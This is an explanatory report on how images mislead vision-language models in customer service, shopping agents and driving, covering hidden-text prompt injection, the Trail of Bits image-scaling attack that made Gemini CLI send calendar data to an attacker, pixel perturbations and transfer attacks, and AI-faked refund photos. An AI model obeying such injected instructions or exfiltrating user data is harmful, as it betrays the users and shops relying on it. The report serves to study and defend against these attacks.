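# Risks of vision-enabled chatbots in customer service, healthcare imaging and autonomous perception

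## What is a vision-enabled chatbot, and how can an image mislead it?

A vision-enabled chatbot is an assistant that accepts images as well as text. It runs on a vision-language model (VLM), which uses both to write an answer or choose an action, such as approving a refund or slowing a car. The images can come from users' uploads or from a camera that feeds the model continuously.

In customer service, chatbots read the screenshots, receipts and photos of damage that customers send. In healthcare imaging, vision-language models (VLMs) describe X-rays, scans and skin photos, and sometimes propose a diagnosis. In autonomous perception, cars, drones and robots pass camera frames to a VLM that describes the surroundings or suggests the next move.

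An adversarial image is any image that somebody creates or alters to make the model err or do what the attacker wants. VLMs also misread many ordinary images, and much of the work in judging this field is telling these mistakes apart from the effects of attacks.

### From pixels to an answer

A digital colour picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. The software first cuts the grid into small squares. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide to the company's Claude models, gives the size as 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture 1,000 pixels on each side becomes 36 rows of 36, or 1,296 squares. OpenAI uses squares of 32 by 32 pixels for its GPT-6 Astra model. Both companies shrink pictures that exceed certain limits before cutting them up, which can make small print illegible.

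A neural network called the vision encoder then turns each square into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents what that part of the picture contains. Another component, the projector, converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model takes the converted vectors together with the typed text and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write the whole chain in one line:

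y = L(M(f(I)), T)

Here I is the image, f the encoder, M the projector, T the typed text, L the language model and y the answer.

The encoder held only 1.6% to 18% of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in the four open models attacked in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026). But the language model receives only the vectors that the encoder produces, not the picture itself. So if the vectors for a tank resemble those for an ambulance, the language model cannot check the picture to correct the error.

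A modern VLM can read text in a picture the same way, directly from the vectors. Some products instead run a separate optical character recognition (OCR) program and paste the result into the prompt. Either way, the text in the picture becomes part of the language model's input.

### Why no firm line separates data from commands

Suppose a customer uploads a screenshot to a shop's chatbot. The language model receives a single sequence containing the shop's instructions (say, never to promise a refund above $50), the customer's question, and about a thousand vectors that encode the screenshot. It computes each token of its reply from the whole sequence.

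In prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in input meant only as material for the system to process. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker writes into the prompt, from indirect injection, in which the instruction is in outside content, such as a web page, that the system processes later.

Engineers removed a comparable flaw from older systems. Telephone networks once carried switching commands on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a new signalling system fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, where whistling could not affect them. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers now send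 the command and the typed text separately, so the database never executes the text.

Language models do not separate data from instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'", so developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they could SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because an outsider can persuade it to use its privileges.

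Developers try to teach the model which instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that assigns each instruction an authority level for the model to follow. This probably helps a good deal. But the model applies this ranking because it has learned to, and David C counts such training among the attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that does not inherently make one.

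Images make the problem harder because a system sometimes needs to follow the instructions that appear in them. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving agent that encounters the words "TURN RIGHT". If the sign directs traffic around a roadblock, the agent must obey it. If it points to a car park, the agent should drive on. If a malicious person has put it up beside a cliff, obeying it would be fatal. The pixels of the three signs can be identical, and they don't show who put the sign there. Chang and colleagues call this trust boundary confusion. Filtering out all written instructions would also remove real warnings, which limits the defences available to a driving agent more than those available to a refund chatbot.

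### Text that the model obeys

Visual prompt injection means placing text in an image, visibly or not, that the model treats as an instruction or as authoritative information. The best-known early example dates from October 2023, just after OpenAI added image input to GPT-4. Riley Goodside uploaded what looked like a blank white square and asked the model what it said. The model replied that it did not know, and added that the cosmetics chain Sephora had a 10% off sale. The square contained instructions to give that reply, written in off-white letters too faint for a person to notice. *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V* (Willison, 2023) describes this case and two others.

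In one of those, Meet Patel used plainly legible text to make the model greet him instead of describing the picture. Johann Rehberger's more serious example used a cartoon robot whose speech bubbles contained instructions to put a summary of the conversation into a web address on a server he controlled. When the chat window tried to load an image from that address, the summary of the private conversation appeared in his server's logs. All three men were demonstrating a weakness, and none of these cases was a real theft. They show that the hidden text need not be sophisticated. Willison attributed the problem to gullibility, which nobody can simply train away, because a model that stopped following instructions would be useless.

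Models differ greatly in how readily they follow text in pictures. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) gave four models 1,000 harmful requests from a public test set, each as typed text and as black letters on a white image, with the providers' filters off. The figures below show the share of requests each model complied with, using the most successful letter size for the images.

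| Model | Typed text | Text as an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |

A filter that inspects only typed text will miss instructions in an image. And, as *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, someone who cannot type to the model can still put words in front of its camera. But the image was never the stronger route overall. The test also favored the attacker in one respect, because the accompanying prompt told the model to follow whatever the image said. A customer's question about a broken kettle would not include that instruction.

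Balakrishnan and colleagues also investigated why some images work. They used two separate encoders to measure the distance between the vector of each image and the vector of the same words as text. The attack succeeded more often when this distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 across twelve letter sizes. This is consistent with the idea that the model treats a picture of a sentence much as it treats the sentence itself, but does not prove it. Very small letters are hard to read, which would raise the distance and lower the success rate whatever the mechanism.

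### Pixels that shift the vectors

A perturbation contains no words at all. It is a small, calculated change to pixel values that alters the model's answer and that a person can hardly see. Write x for the original image and d for the list of changes:

altered image = x + d, with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The limit ε (epsilon) is the most that any single value may change. With a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3% of the full range. Researchers often write this limit as 8/255. Zini and colleagues used a limit of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 13 steps out of 255, and made one model describe a military tank as an ambulance.

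Such a faint change can have a large effect because an image has a great many pixels and the changes all push the model's output in the same direction. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million values. Suppose a crude model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results, with weights that are equal in size but positive for some pixels and negative for others. If random noise moves each value up or down by 8 steps, the effects mostly cancel out. If an attacker instead matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the effects add up, and the total moves about 1,700 times as far (the square root of three million). Real encoders are more complex, but they respond to very small changes similarly enough for the attack to work.

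Changes kept within the same limit can be easier to see in some images than in others. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) note in *When Background Matters* that noise which is invisible in a colour photograph can stand out on a greyscale medical scan. A limit can also be an average. Zhang and colleagues state theirs as 8/255, but their method makes larger changes to the parts of the picture that matter to its description, so individual pixels there can change by more than 8/255.

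An attacker who cannot edit the image file can change the scene in front of the camera, for instance by adding a patch. A patch is a pattern, printed on a sticker or poster for example, with colours calculated in the same way. Because a patch does not need to be invisible, it can strongly change a small area of the image, but it has to keep working as the camera moves and the light changes.

### Pictures of things that did not happen

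A fabricated image is a generated or edited picture offered as evidence of an event that never happened. For example, a customer who wants a refund might send a photograph edited to show a cracked screen when the real screen is intact. The VLM may describe the photograph perfectly, but the mistake is accepting it as evidence, so describing images more accurately does not necessarily make a model safer.

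Anthropic warns that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated. Neither Claude nor OpenAI's models receive the metadata in an image file, which can record the camera or editing software used. The company using the chatbot has to examine any metadata with another part of its system.

The categories can overlap. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) traces a line of research from instructions in retrieved documents, through image and audio perturbations that encode an instruction, to harmful requests drawn as text in a picture. A calculated change to an image's pixels can therefore convey a command without any visible text.

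### How attackers find a perturbation

Anybody can write text on a picture. A perturbation takes computation, and how much depends on the attacker's access to the model.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals, as anyone who downloads an open model does. Zini and colleagues used only the encoder. They chose a target picture and measured the distance between its vectors and those of the picture they wanted to disguise. The gradient of that distance shows which way to change each pixel to reduce it. Their program changed all the pixels slightly, pulled back any that had exceeded the limit, and repeated. On one model this took around 100 seconds per image, whereas working through the entire VLM ran for over 20 minutes without success.

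Making the models describe an image wrongly was far easier than making them give a chosen description. At the limit of 0.05, between 93% and 99.8% of attacks made the four models describe something other than the original subject. Attacks meant to produce the description of a particular, randomly chosen picture succeeded from 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% on Granite-Vision. An attacker who wants a car to miss a pedestrian only has to disrupt the model's description, while one who wants a chatbot to recite a false bank account number has to control what it says.

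In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the answers. One approach is to send many slightly different versions of an image, note which changes move the answer in the desired direction, and use them to estimate the gradient. This is slow and leaves many near-identical images in the provider's logs.

A transfer attack avoids that trail because the attacker develops the perturbation on a model he can download, then uses it against one he cannot. He hopes that the two models' encoders share weaknesses because they learned from similar pictures. A popular stand-in is CLIP, a family of public encoders trained to give pictures and their captions similar numerical representations. Zhang and colleagues explain that transfer often fails because the perturbation must also disrupt the target model's encoder, and the disruption must then persist through the projector and the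 language model. They found little overlap in which squares of a picture were most important to different encoders. They therefore concentrated the changes on the regions that best matched a written caption, since these varied less between models.

The attackers used three CLIP encoders and sent the target no trial queries. They spoiled GPT-5.4's captions in 81.7% of cases, against 63.7% for the best earlier method, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's in 66.8%. These rates are high for closed commercial systems, and they make it hard to argue that keeping a model's internals secret is enough protection. But they again measure disruption, and do not show that the attackers could have dictated the captions.

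### What a success rate leaves out

Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing who supplies the image. A customer can submit any real or fabricated photo, and a passer-by can hold up a sign to a car, but an attacker would normally need access to a hospital's systems to alter a scan. The attacker's access to the model also matters, because a white-box result on a small open model may not carry over to a commercial one.

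The harm a misleading image can do also depends on what the model may do with its answer. David C's rule of thumb is to assume that a successful injection lets the attacker directly use every tool the model can operate. A false sentence is a nuisance if a clerk reads and discards it, but it causes a financial loss in a system that issues refunds automatically. For this reason, many defences restrict the model's powers instead of trying to perfect its reading.

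Measures of an attack's success can also depend on the baseline error, which is how often the model is wrong on unaltered images. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that their models can misread rotated images and give approximate counts, and both advise against using their general models to interpret CT scans. Suppose a model misreads 20 of 100 unaltered images, and after an attack it misreads 50, including the original 20. Counting all the errors gives an attack success rate of 50%. Counting only the new errors gives 30 out of the 80 images it first read correctly, or 37.5%. Zhang and colleagues count only new errors in their classification and question-answering tests. Zini and colleagues have a language model compare the descriptions from before and after the attack, but do not subtract the changes that harmless noise of the same strength would have caused. Their results of 93% and above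 therefore probably make the attack look somewhat more effective than it is.

The definition of the goal can matter even more. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) tested perturbations limited to 16/255 on open models, with an ordinary user asking harmless questions, and scored the same 6,615 pairs of answers in two ways. The answer changed in 66.4% of pairs, but any trace of the attacker's chosen content appeared in 0.756% (50 pairs), and the exact phrase in only two pairs. The 66.4% is an average across models that differed sharply, since BLIP-2's answers never changed and the other models' answers changed almost every time.

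Perturbations can deliver a message more often than this result suggests. Liu and Lao built an attack image and then transferred its effect onto ordinary photographs, a step they acknowledge erases part of the message. They also cite earlier white-box work that controlled the output of the open model LLaVA at least 80% of the time. Their result is still a good reason to distrust any headline success rate that counts every changed answer.

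Comparing attack success rates between studies requires even more care. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken careless comparisons to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. They ask that the threat model and the definition of success match, and that the human or automated judge of the answers be accurate. The number of tries allowed must also match. An attack that works 1% of the time on a single try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, so two researchers could accurately report very different figures for the same weakness.

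## What could an image make a customer service agent do?

A support chatbot that only answers questions can give a customer bad advice. If the shop has also connected the chatbot to its order and payment systems, a misleading image could cost the shop money or expose someone's personal details. The possible damage depends mainly on which actions the shop lets the chatbot take without staff approval.

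### What support agents can see and do

Fin, an AI agent from the customer service software company Intercom, answers customers by chat and email. Sher explains in *How Fin Vision understands images* that Fin automatically reads the screenshots, photos and scanned documents that customers send, and that businesses cannot turn this off. A vision model converts each image into a text description, which can include any words in the picture, the labels on buttons, and details such as order numbers and error codes. The description becomes part of the conversation, and Fin processes it as it would a typed message.

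What Fin does next depends on guidance that the business writes in ordinary language. In one of Sher's examples, a customer sends a receipt and asks for a refund. Fin checks whether the purchase was made within the past 30 days and, if so, guides the customer through the refund. In another, Fin reads the name and date of birth from a photo of an ID and proceeds with verification if they match the account. This seems to conflict with Sher's statement that Intercom prompts its vision models not to extract identification details.

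Gorgias, which makes support software for online shops, has a similar feature that is on by default for email, web chat, Instagram, Facebook Messenger and WhatsApp. Gorgias' *How AI Agent uses Vision to understand images* includes sample guidance to offer a replacement or refund if a picture clearly shows a damaged item, without passing the case to a human. According to Gorgias' *20/20 Vision*, when the company extended image reading from email to chat, shops' existing instructions applied there automatically. A shop could therefore start acting on pictures in chat without choosing to. Businesses on Salesforce's Agentforce platform had to opt in, since Salesforce (2025) showed them how to build an action that lets their agents use images.

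Three company guides describe what such agents can do once a shop connects them to its systems: Intercom's *AI agents that take action*, Gorgias' *AI Agent Actions* and Rep AI's *Handle Damaged Product Reports Automatically with the Damaged Order Support Skill*.

| Agent | Records it can look up | Refunds and replacements | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | Orders, payments, accounts | Full or partial refunds | Addresses, account details, subscriptions |
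| Gorgias AI Agent | Orders and shipping | Refunds for cancelled, unshipped orders; free reshipment of damaged or lost ones | Delivery address, items in an unshipped order |
| Rep AI's damaged-order feature | Order and delivery details | Refunds after the AI checks a photo | Creates a ticket for staff |

A shop can limit these powers, for example by restricting Fin to retrieving information or by having Rep AI collect photos and leave the decision to staff. But vendors promote refunds based on a photo alone. Rep AI advertises two to three minutes from complaint to refund, and Dalley, in *Fin Tasks explained*, writes that Fin can analyse images of damaged orders and issue a refund "without needing human intervention". Intercom reports that Fin resolves 76% of conversations without a human agent, but that average covers every kind of query, so it does not show how many refunds depend on a picture.

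### From upload to refund

Suppose a shop sells a $60 kettle and lets its agent refund damaged goods within seven days of delivery. A customer gives an order number and uploads a photo of a broken spout. The vision model describes the photo, and the agent receives this description, the customer's message and the shop's guidance. The agent looks up the order, checks the delivery date, and tells the payment system to refund $60.

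A misleading image can corrupt the description, and through it the agent's decision, but it cannot alter the delivery date in the shop's database, so it matters where each fact comes from. Gorgias' *Create an action for AI Agent* lets shops set conditions that must be met before an action runs, using either stored order data or information the agent collects during the conversation. Checking stored data to confirm that an order has not shipped would work even if an image had completely fooled the model, but checking a date the agent copied from a receipt would not.

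Fin converts images into text, and its descriptions can include the words in the image, since businesses want the order numbers and error messages. An instruction in a screenshot could therefore reach the conversation intact, unless Intercom filters it out first. *Image-based Prompt Injection* suggests replacing images with descriptions as a defence, provided the descriptions are sanitised.

### A customer who wants an undeserved refund

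A dishonest customer can already type any instruction to the agent, so putting one in a picture gains him little unless the shop's filters inspect only typed text. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that harmful requests succeeded less often as images than as typed text. Editing the photo to show damage is probably an easier fraud, and it requires no injected instructions.

Whichever method he uses, the harm is an unauthorised refund, which depends on the agent being allowed to issue refunds without staff approval. If the refund tool accepts only the customer's own order and the amount he paid, the shop loses $60 each time. If the agent can choose the order and the amount, the loss could be much larger.

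Obtaining another person's data depends on a different permission, which lets the agent look up records without properly checking who is asking. Rep AI's agent asks for an order number and an email address, phone number or ZIP code. Someone who has photographed a neighbour's packing slip may well have enough of these details to pass, though they could also fool a human clerk who asked the same questions. Fin can instead email the customer a one-time code, which would not appear on the packing slip.

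*Image-based Prompt Injection* gives some idea of how readily a model follows an instruction in a photograph. The researchers added text to everyday photos from COCO, a public collection, telling GPT-4-turbo to output a set phrase instead of describing the scene. They sent each version to the model five times. When the text was in bright lettering across the centre, the 12 wordings they tried succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. In a separate test of much smaller text, the average success rate fell with lettering size, from 38% at the largest to zero at the smallest.

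The researchers then tried to hide the text by matching its colour to the background. When they matched each letter to the patch behind it, success never exceeded 25%, and when they blended the letters in pixel by pixel, it never exceeded 10%. The model often could not read such faint text. A single colour close to the average of a plain area of the photo worked better, succeeding 41% of the time, and 64% when the text also named the objects in the photo and told the model to ignore them.

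The results for visible text are more relevant than the 64% figure to a customer dealing with a fully automatic refund system. Nobody looks at the picture before the agent acts, so he has little need to hide his text. However, both sets of results come from conditions very different from those at a support desk. The model received the image with no accompanying text, so no shop policy or customer question competed with the instruction, and repeating a phrase is easier than operating a refund tool correctly. GPT-4-turbo is also several generations behind the current models.

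### An image that an innocent customer forwards

A customer may also pass on an image that someone else made. Intercom lists identifying phishing screenshots among Fin's uses for financial companies, so some customers will send it images that criminals designed to deceive people. In this case, the customer is a victim whose interests match the company's, and the attacker never speaks to the agent.

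The easiest attack is to make the agent repeat a harmful link or a false telephone number. The agent needs no account access to do this, only the ability to reply, and the customer may trust the link because it comes from the bank's own chatbot.

An attacker can use an image to steal the customer's data only if the agent can both look up the customer's record and send it to the attacker, for example with an email tool. A chatbot that can reply only to the customer can't do this unless the chat window loads images from outside addresses, the weakness that Rehberger exploited in 2023.

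An attacker could also try to redirect a parcel if the agent is allowed to change delivery addresses. Gorgias's agent asks the shopper to confirm a new address, so an innocent customer has a chance to notice a wrong one. Shops can require the shopper's confirmation for other actions too, and Gorgias turns this on automatically for irreversible ones such as cancelling an order. Confirmation does not stop a dishonest customer, who will confirm his own refund.

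The instruction usually has to be invisible so that the customer forwards the picture without suspicion. The security company Trail of Bits hid instructions by exploiting how software shrinks large images before a model receives them. Suppose a program reduces a picture to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from every block of 16. An attacker who sets those pixels controls what the small picture shows, while the other 15 in each block keep the large one looking normal. Many programs instead blend neighbouring pixels, but they give some more weight than others, and an attacker can concentrate on those. The researchers first had to identify each product's shrinking method by studying how it distorted test patterns.

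In the main demonstration in Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, a Google command-line tool. An instruction appeared when the picture was shrunk, and the model followed it, using Zapier, a service that connects applications, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The default settings for the Zapier connection approved every tool call automatically, so the user was never asked for permission.

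The method also worked on Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another AI product. In Vertex AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers, the screen showed the original image while the model received the altered one. This is the closest of the tests to a real attack, because the products were commercial and the stolen calendar data reached the attacker's inbox. But the target of that theft was a personal assistant with broad permissions. Trail of Bits gives no success rate and does not list Fin or Gorgias among the products it tested.

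In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) hid messages by laying very faint text over the centre of an image, then adding a perturbation that brought the image's vectors closer to those of the intended message. Together, these changes shifted each pixel value by no more than 16/255 of the full range. The researchers calculated the changes using three public encoders, then tested the altered images on four closed models. In one task, the models captioned 100 photographs, and the attack aimed to make them give the attacker's recommendation, such as searching for a particular website. In the other, they answered 100 science questions, and the attack aimed to make them answer "None of the above".

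| Model | Captions: success | Science questions: success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 2% |

A repeat of the captioning test on 1,000 images gave success rates of 65% for GPT-4o, 54% for GPT-5 and 73% for Gemini 2.5, so the high rates were not due to a small sample. They are far above the 0.756% that Liu and Lao found for any trace of an attacker's content within the same pixel limit. The faint lettering may partly explain the difference. When Ding and colleagues left it out, success on GPT-4o's captions fell from 74% to 54%.

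The threshold for success was generous, though. A language model scored how closely each answer matched the target, and any score above 0.3 counted. Captions averaged 0.34 on GPT-4o and 0.25 on GPT-5, so many successes were probably loose matches, and some may have been captions that merely reported the hidden words. The science results are stronger evidence of control. Their average score was 0.82 on GPT-4o, and two much weaker attacks produced the target answer at most 3% of the time, so the models seldom gave it by accident.

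Neither task involved a shop policy, account or tool, but the captioning test resembles the first stage of Fin's process, in which a vision model describes the customer's picture. A corrupted description would be enough to mislead a later model about the picture's contents, but Ding and colleagues did not test whether it could make that model issue a refund or send out data. The contrast between Claude 4.5 and the other models suggests that a shop's exposure depends heavily on which model its supplier uses.

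### A product picture that misleads a buyer's agent

Some agents work for the buyer instead of the shop. A person might ask one to buy the cheapest suitable coffee machine, and the agent looks at screenshots of an online marketplace and taps on a product. A merchant who wants to sell a more expensive machine controls only the photo of his own product, but the agent has to look at that photo. By altering it, he could get the agent to buy his machine instead, but only if the agent is allowed to pay without asking the buyer.

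Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, tested this with 200 simulated scenarios based on Amazon, eBay and Taobao, each offering one cheap and one expensive product. They altered only the expensive product's photo, by no more than about 8/255, and left the displayed prices alone. They designed the change to make the model more likely to output the expensive product's screen position, and to move that product's vector towards the average for 500 cheap items.

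With white-box access, the attack made two open shopping agents choose the expensive product in 82% and 79% of scenarios. The agents made this mistake 4% of the time with the original photos, and random noise raised the first agent's rate only to 7%, so the attack's calculated pattern caused most of the errors. A visible "Best Deal" label fooled the first agent 32% of the time, and a pop-up fooled it 45% of the time. The attack still worked 72% of the time after heavy JPEG compression, which matters because a marketplace may compress the photos that merchants upload.

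An image can make an agent disregard a price that it can read. In 45% of the successful attacks that the researchers examined, the agent acknowledged the high price but described the product as good value or a basic model. In another 30% it ignored the price, and in the remaining 25% it matched the wrong price to the product. In one model, the share of attention on the price text fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Qian and Kang sensibly treat the agent's explanations as symptoms, since a model's account of its own choice may not reveal the cause.

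Transfer attacks on closed models succeeded less often, at 41% on GPT-4o, 39% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 35% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2% with unaltered photos. All three models are old. Each chose a screen position in a single step and did not complete a purchase.

The attacker also needed to know where his product would appear on the screen. A real merchant usually cannot predict which products a marketplace will show beside his, or in what order. When the researchers dropped the part of the perturbation that targeted the screen position, its success rate on the first agent was only 39%. On a real marketplace, the rate would probably be well below 82%, though a merchant with thousands of automated visitors could profit from a much lower rate.

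### Has anybody done this to a real support desk?

None of these studies documents a criminal using an injected instruction or a perturbation to exploit a live support agent. Trail of Bits demonstrated its attack on a system it had set up, and Qian and Kang carried out no real transactions and uploaded no altered images to public shops.

The lack of documented cases is only slightly reassuring. A refund that an agent issues after an injection may look like any other in the payment records, and a shop that discovers one has little reason to publicise it. The lack of cases therefore suggests that nobody has reported a large theft, but it is weaker evidence that nobody has tried a small one.

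### Who pays when a support chatbot errs?

The best-known ruling concerns a text chatbot that nobody had attacked. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow applications after the journey. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

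In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to distrust it or check its answer against another page. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

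The ruling's reasoning probably extends to an innocent customer who loses money by following a harmful link from a shop's chatbot. The customer would still have to show that the shop had been careless, and the shop might answer that a criminal had deceived its system. This defence weakens as the risk becomes better known. The ruling would not help a customer who tricked the chatbot himself, because he could not claim to have reasonably relied on its answer. It also does not settle who pays when a merchant's photo misleads an agent that works for the buyer.

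The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has since taken a similar position. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says businesses are responsible if an agent they use breaks the law. *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that a business answers for an AI agent as it would for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A shop could not escape its duties to customers by blaming Intercom or Gorgias, although its contract with them might let it recover some of the cost.

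The sums can be much larger than Moffatt's. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the CMA can, without first going to court, fine a business that breaks UK consumer law up to a tenth of its global turnover and order it to pay compensation. If the loss is instead an undeserved refund, the shop has already paid it and must try to get the money back from the customer.

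## Can fabricated photographs deceive automated refund and claims checks?

Unlike injected text or a perturbation, a fabricated photograph can deceive a shop even when the vision model describes it correctly. Some models can notice signs that a picture is artificial, but a customer can avoid that test by damaging part of the product himself and sending a genuine photograph with a false story.

### How a photograph turns into a refund

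Under a refund-only policy, the customer gets the money back and keeps the product, so the shop can't inspect it and a photograph may be the only evidence that anything was wrong. Such policies exist because collecting goods like a box of rotten fruit costs more than they are worth. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, compared the policies of 14 platforms and found refunds without returns at Amazon, eBay, Walmart and Chinese platforms such as Taobao and Douyin.

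Platforms approve many small claims with hardly any scrutiny. A worker who handled after-sales cases for Taobao told the researchers that refund-only appeals of up to 20 yuan (about $3) were "basically directly approved". A merchant said a normal account's first few requests were also approved directly, and a worker for the delivery platform Meituan described automated refunds after "just two pictures".

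Paying claims without checking them can make financial sense. Suppose one claim in ten is fake, and a careful check catches six fakes in ten. On a 20-yuan product, checking saves an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × 20 = 1.2 yuan per claim. If the check costs more than that in staff time, the platform saves money by paying every claim. For a 2,000-yuan product, the same calculation gives 120 yuan, which would easily cover the cost of a phone call.

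The customer's calculation is even simpler, because an AI-edited picture costs almost nothing to make and a customer whose claim is refused still has the product. One merchant described customers who send such pictures as betting that the shop can't tell.

### What merchants and platform workers describe

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 29 people. Seventeen had worked as merchants and 13 for platforms, including one who had done both. They sorted the frauds into four phases of a sale.

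Before shipment, organised groups open many accounts with grey-market phone numbers to collect discounts, and use generative AI to give those accounts believable histories. When disputing orders, customers submit pictures of mould on durians, cracks in shoes or snapped phone cases. Some forge chat records that appear to show the merchant agreeing to a refund. A fruit merchant found that somebody had used one manipulated photo to claim compensation from four shops at once. A shop that sees only its own copy has no obvious reason to suspect fraud.

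The third phase is the return. Some platforms refund the customer before the merchant has received the parcel. A fraudster can then keep both the product and the money by sending back a counterfeit or asking the courier to turn the parcel around. In the communication phase, some customers threaten to publish the fake pictures in a bad review. Others persuade the merchant to refund them privately on WeChat, then claim a second refund from the platform, which has no record of the first. Much of this fraud is old and needs no AI. Generative AI mainly makes the evidence easier to fake and opens the fraud to people who lack the skills to use Photoshop.

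The interviews are less clear about whether AI systems analyse these pictures and misjudge them. A Pinduoduo worker said that the platform's bot might mistake an AI-generated image for evidence of a real quality fault. But other participants complained that their platforms' bots used text templates and could not analyse pictures, and one merchant said the system issued refunds based on simple descriptions. In such cases, no vision model processes the fake photo, so none is deceived. The study is therefore better evidence that automated refund procedures pay out on false claims than that VLMs mistake fake pictures for real ones.

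The study also relies on what merchants and workers remember. They could not report fakes they never noticed, and some pictures they suspected may have been genuine. Zhang's team did not interview any fraudsters or measure how common the fraud is.

### Why the merchants' checks fail

Merchants and platform workers have devised many checks, and each has a weakness.

| Check | Why it can work | Why it fails |
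|---|---|---|
| Judging whether the damage is physically plausible | Staff know how a zip or a plastic case really breaks | Image generators now produce plausible damage |
| Asking for more angles or a video | Generators struggle to keep an object consistent between views | Customers refuse, or say they have thrown the product away |
| Reading the file's metadata | It can record the device and the time | Customers can change it, and compression can remove it |
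| Running an AI detector | It may find a watermark or visual flaws | Customers can remove watermarks, and staff distrust the results |
| Searching for earlier copies of the picture | It exposes reused photos | A newly generated picture has no earlier copy |
| Checking the customer's refund history | It exposes repeat offenders | Offenders switch accounts, and a shop sees only its own records |
| Comparing the photo with a video of the packing | It shows the product's original condition | Fresh food can spoil on the way |

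Platforms sometimes make it harder for merchants to check pictures. Xiao (2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily*, quotes the lawyer Wang Jialin, who explains that platforms often compress pictures on upload, which can destroy the original information. The merchant must then prove that a picture is fake without the data that might have shown it.

Inspecting the images more closely does not help much either. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people correctly judged whether images were AI-generated about 61% of the time, and image generators have improved a lot since then.

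Merchants may pay a claim even when they are certain it is fraudulent. Of the 17 merchants, 12 said that gathering evidence was far more burdensome for them than making a claim was for the customer, and 11 described trying to avoid bad reviews and platform penalties. The fruit merchant earned about one yuan per order, too little to justify the time needed to report a customer. A clothing seller thought that a bad review cost more than the sale of several garments. Once a platform has paid and closed a case, merchants find it very hard to recover the money, even if they later discover a problem with the returned goods.

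### What gave the fakes away

In November 2025, a customer in southern China bought eight live crabs from a seller surnamed Gao and reported the next day that six had arrived dead. After seeing photos and videos of the crabs, Gao refunded 195 yuan ($27), according to *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim* (Li, 2025). She then noticed that the crabs' legs were oddly stiff. One video showed two males and four females, while another showed three of each, though both supposedly showed the same six crabs.

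Police confirmed that the buyer had made a video with AI and detained the buyer for eight days. Gao got her money back. The case weakens the common advice to ask for a video, because this buyer supplied at least two. Inconsistencies between the videos helped expose the fraud, but Gao noticed them only after she had paid the refund. She had approved it herself, so fabricated evidence can deceive people as well as software.

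Scott Tannen, head of the American bedding company Boll & Branch, caught a customer's fake photos of torn sheets before paying. The cotton did not fray as real cotton does, and one picture carried an AI watermark. When staff asked to see the damage on a video call, the customer never responded. The company normally ships a replacement as soon as it receives a photo. A review of recent tickets turned up a handful of other suspicious images, and Tannen admitted that some had probably got through, as Modern Retail reports in *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026).

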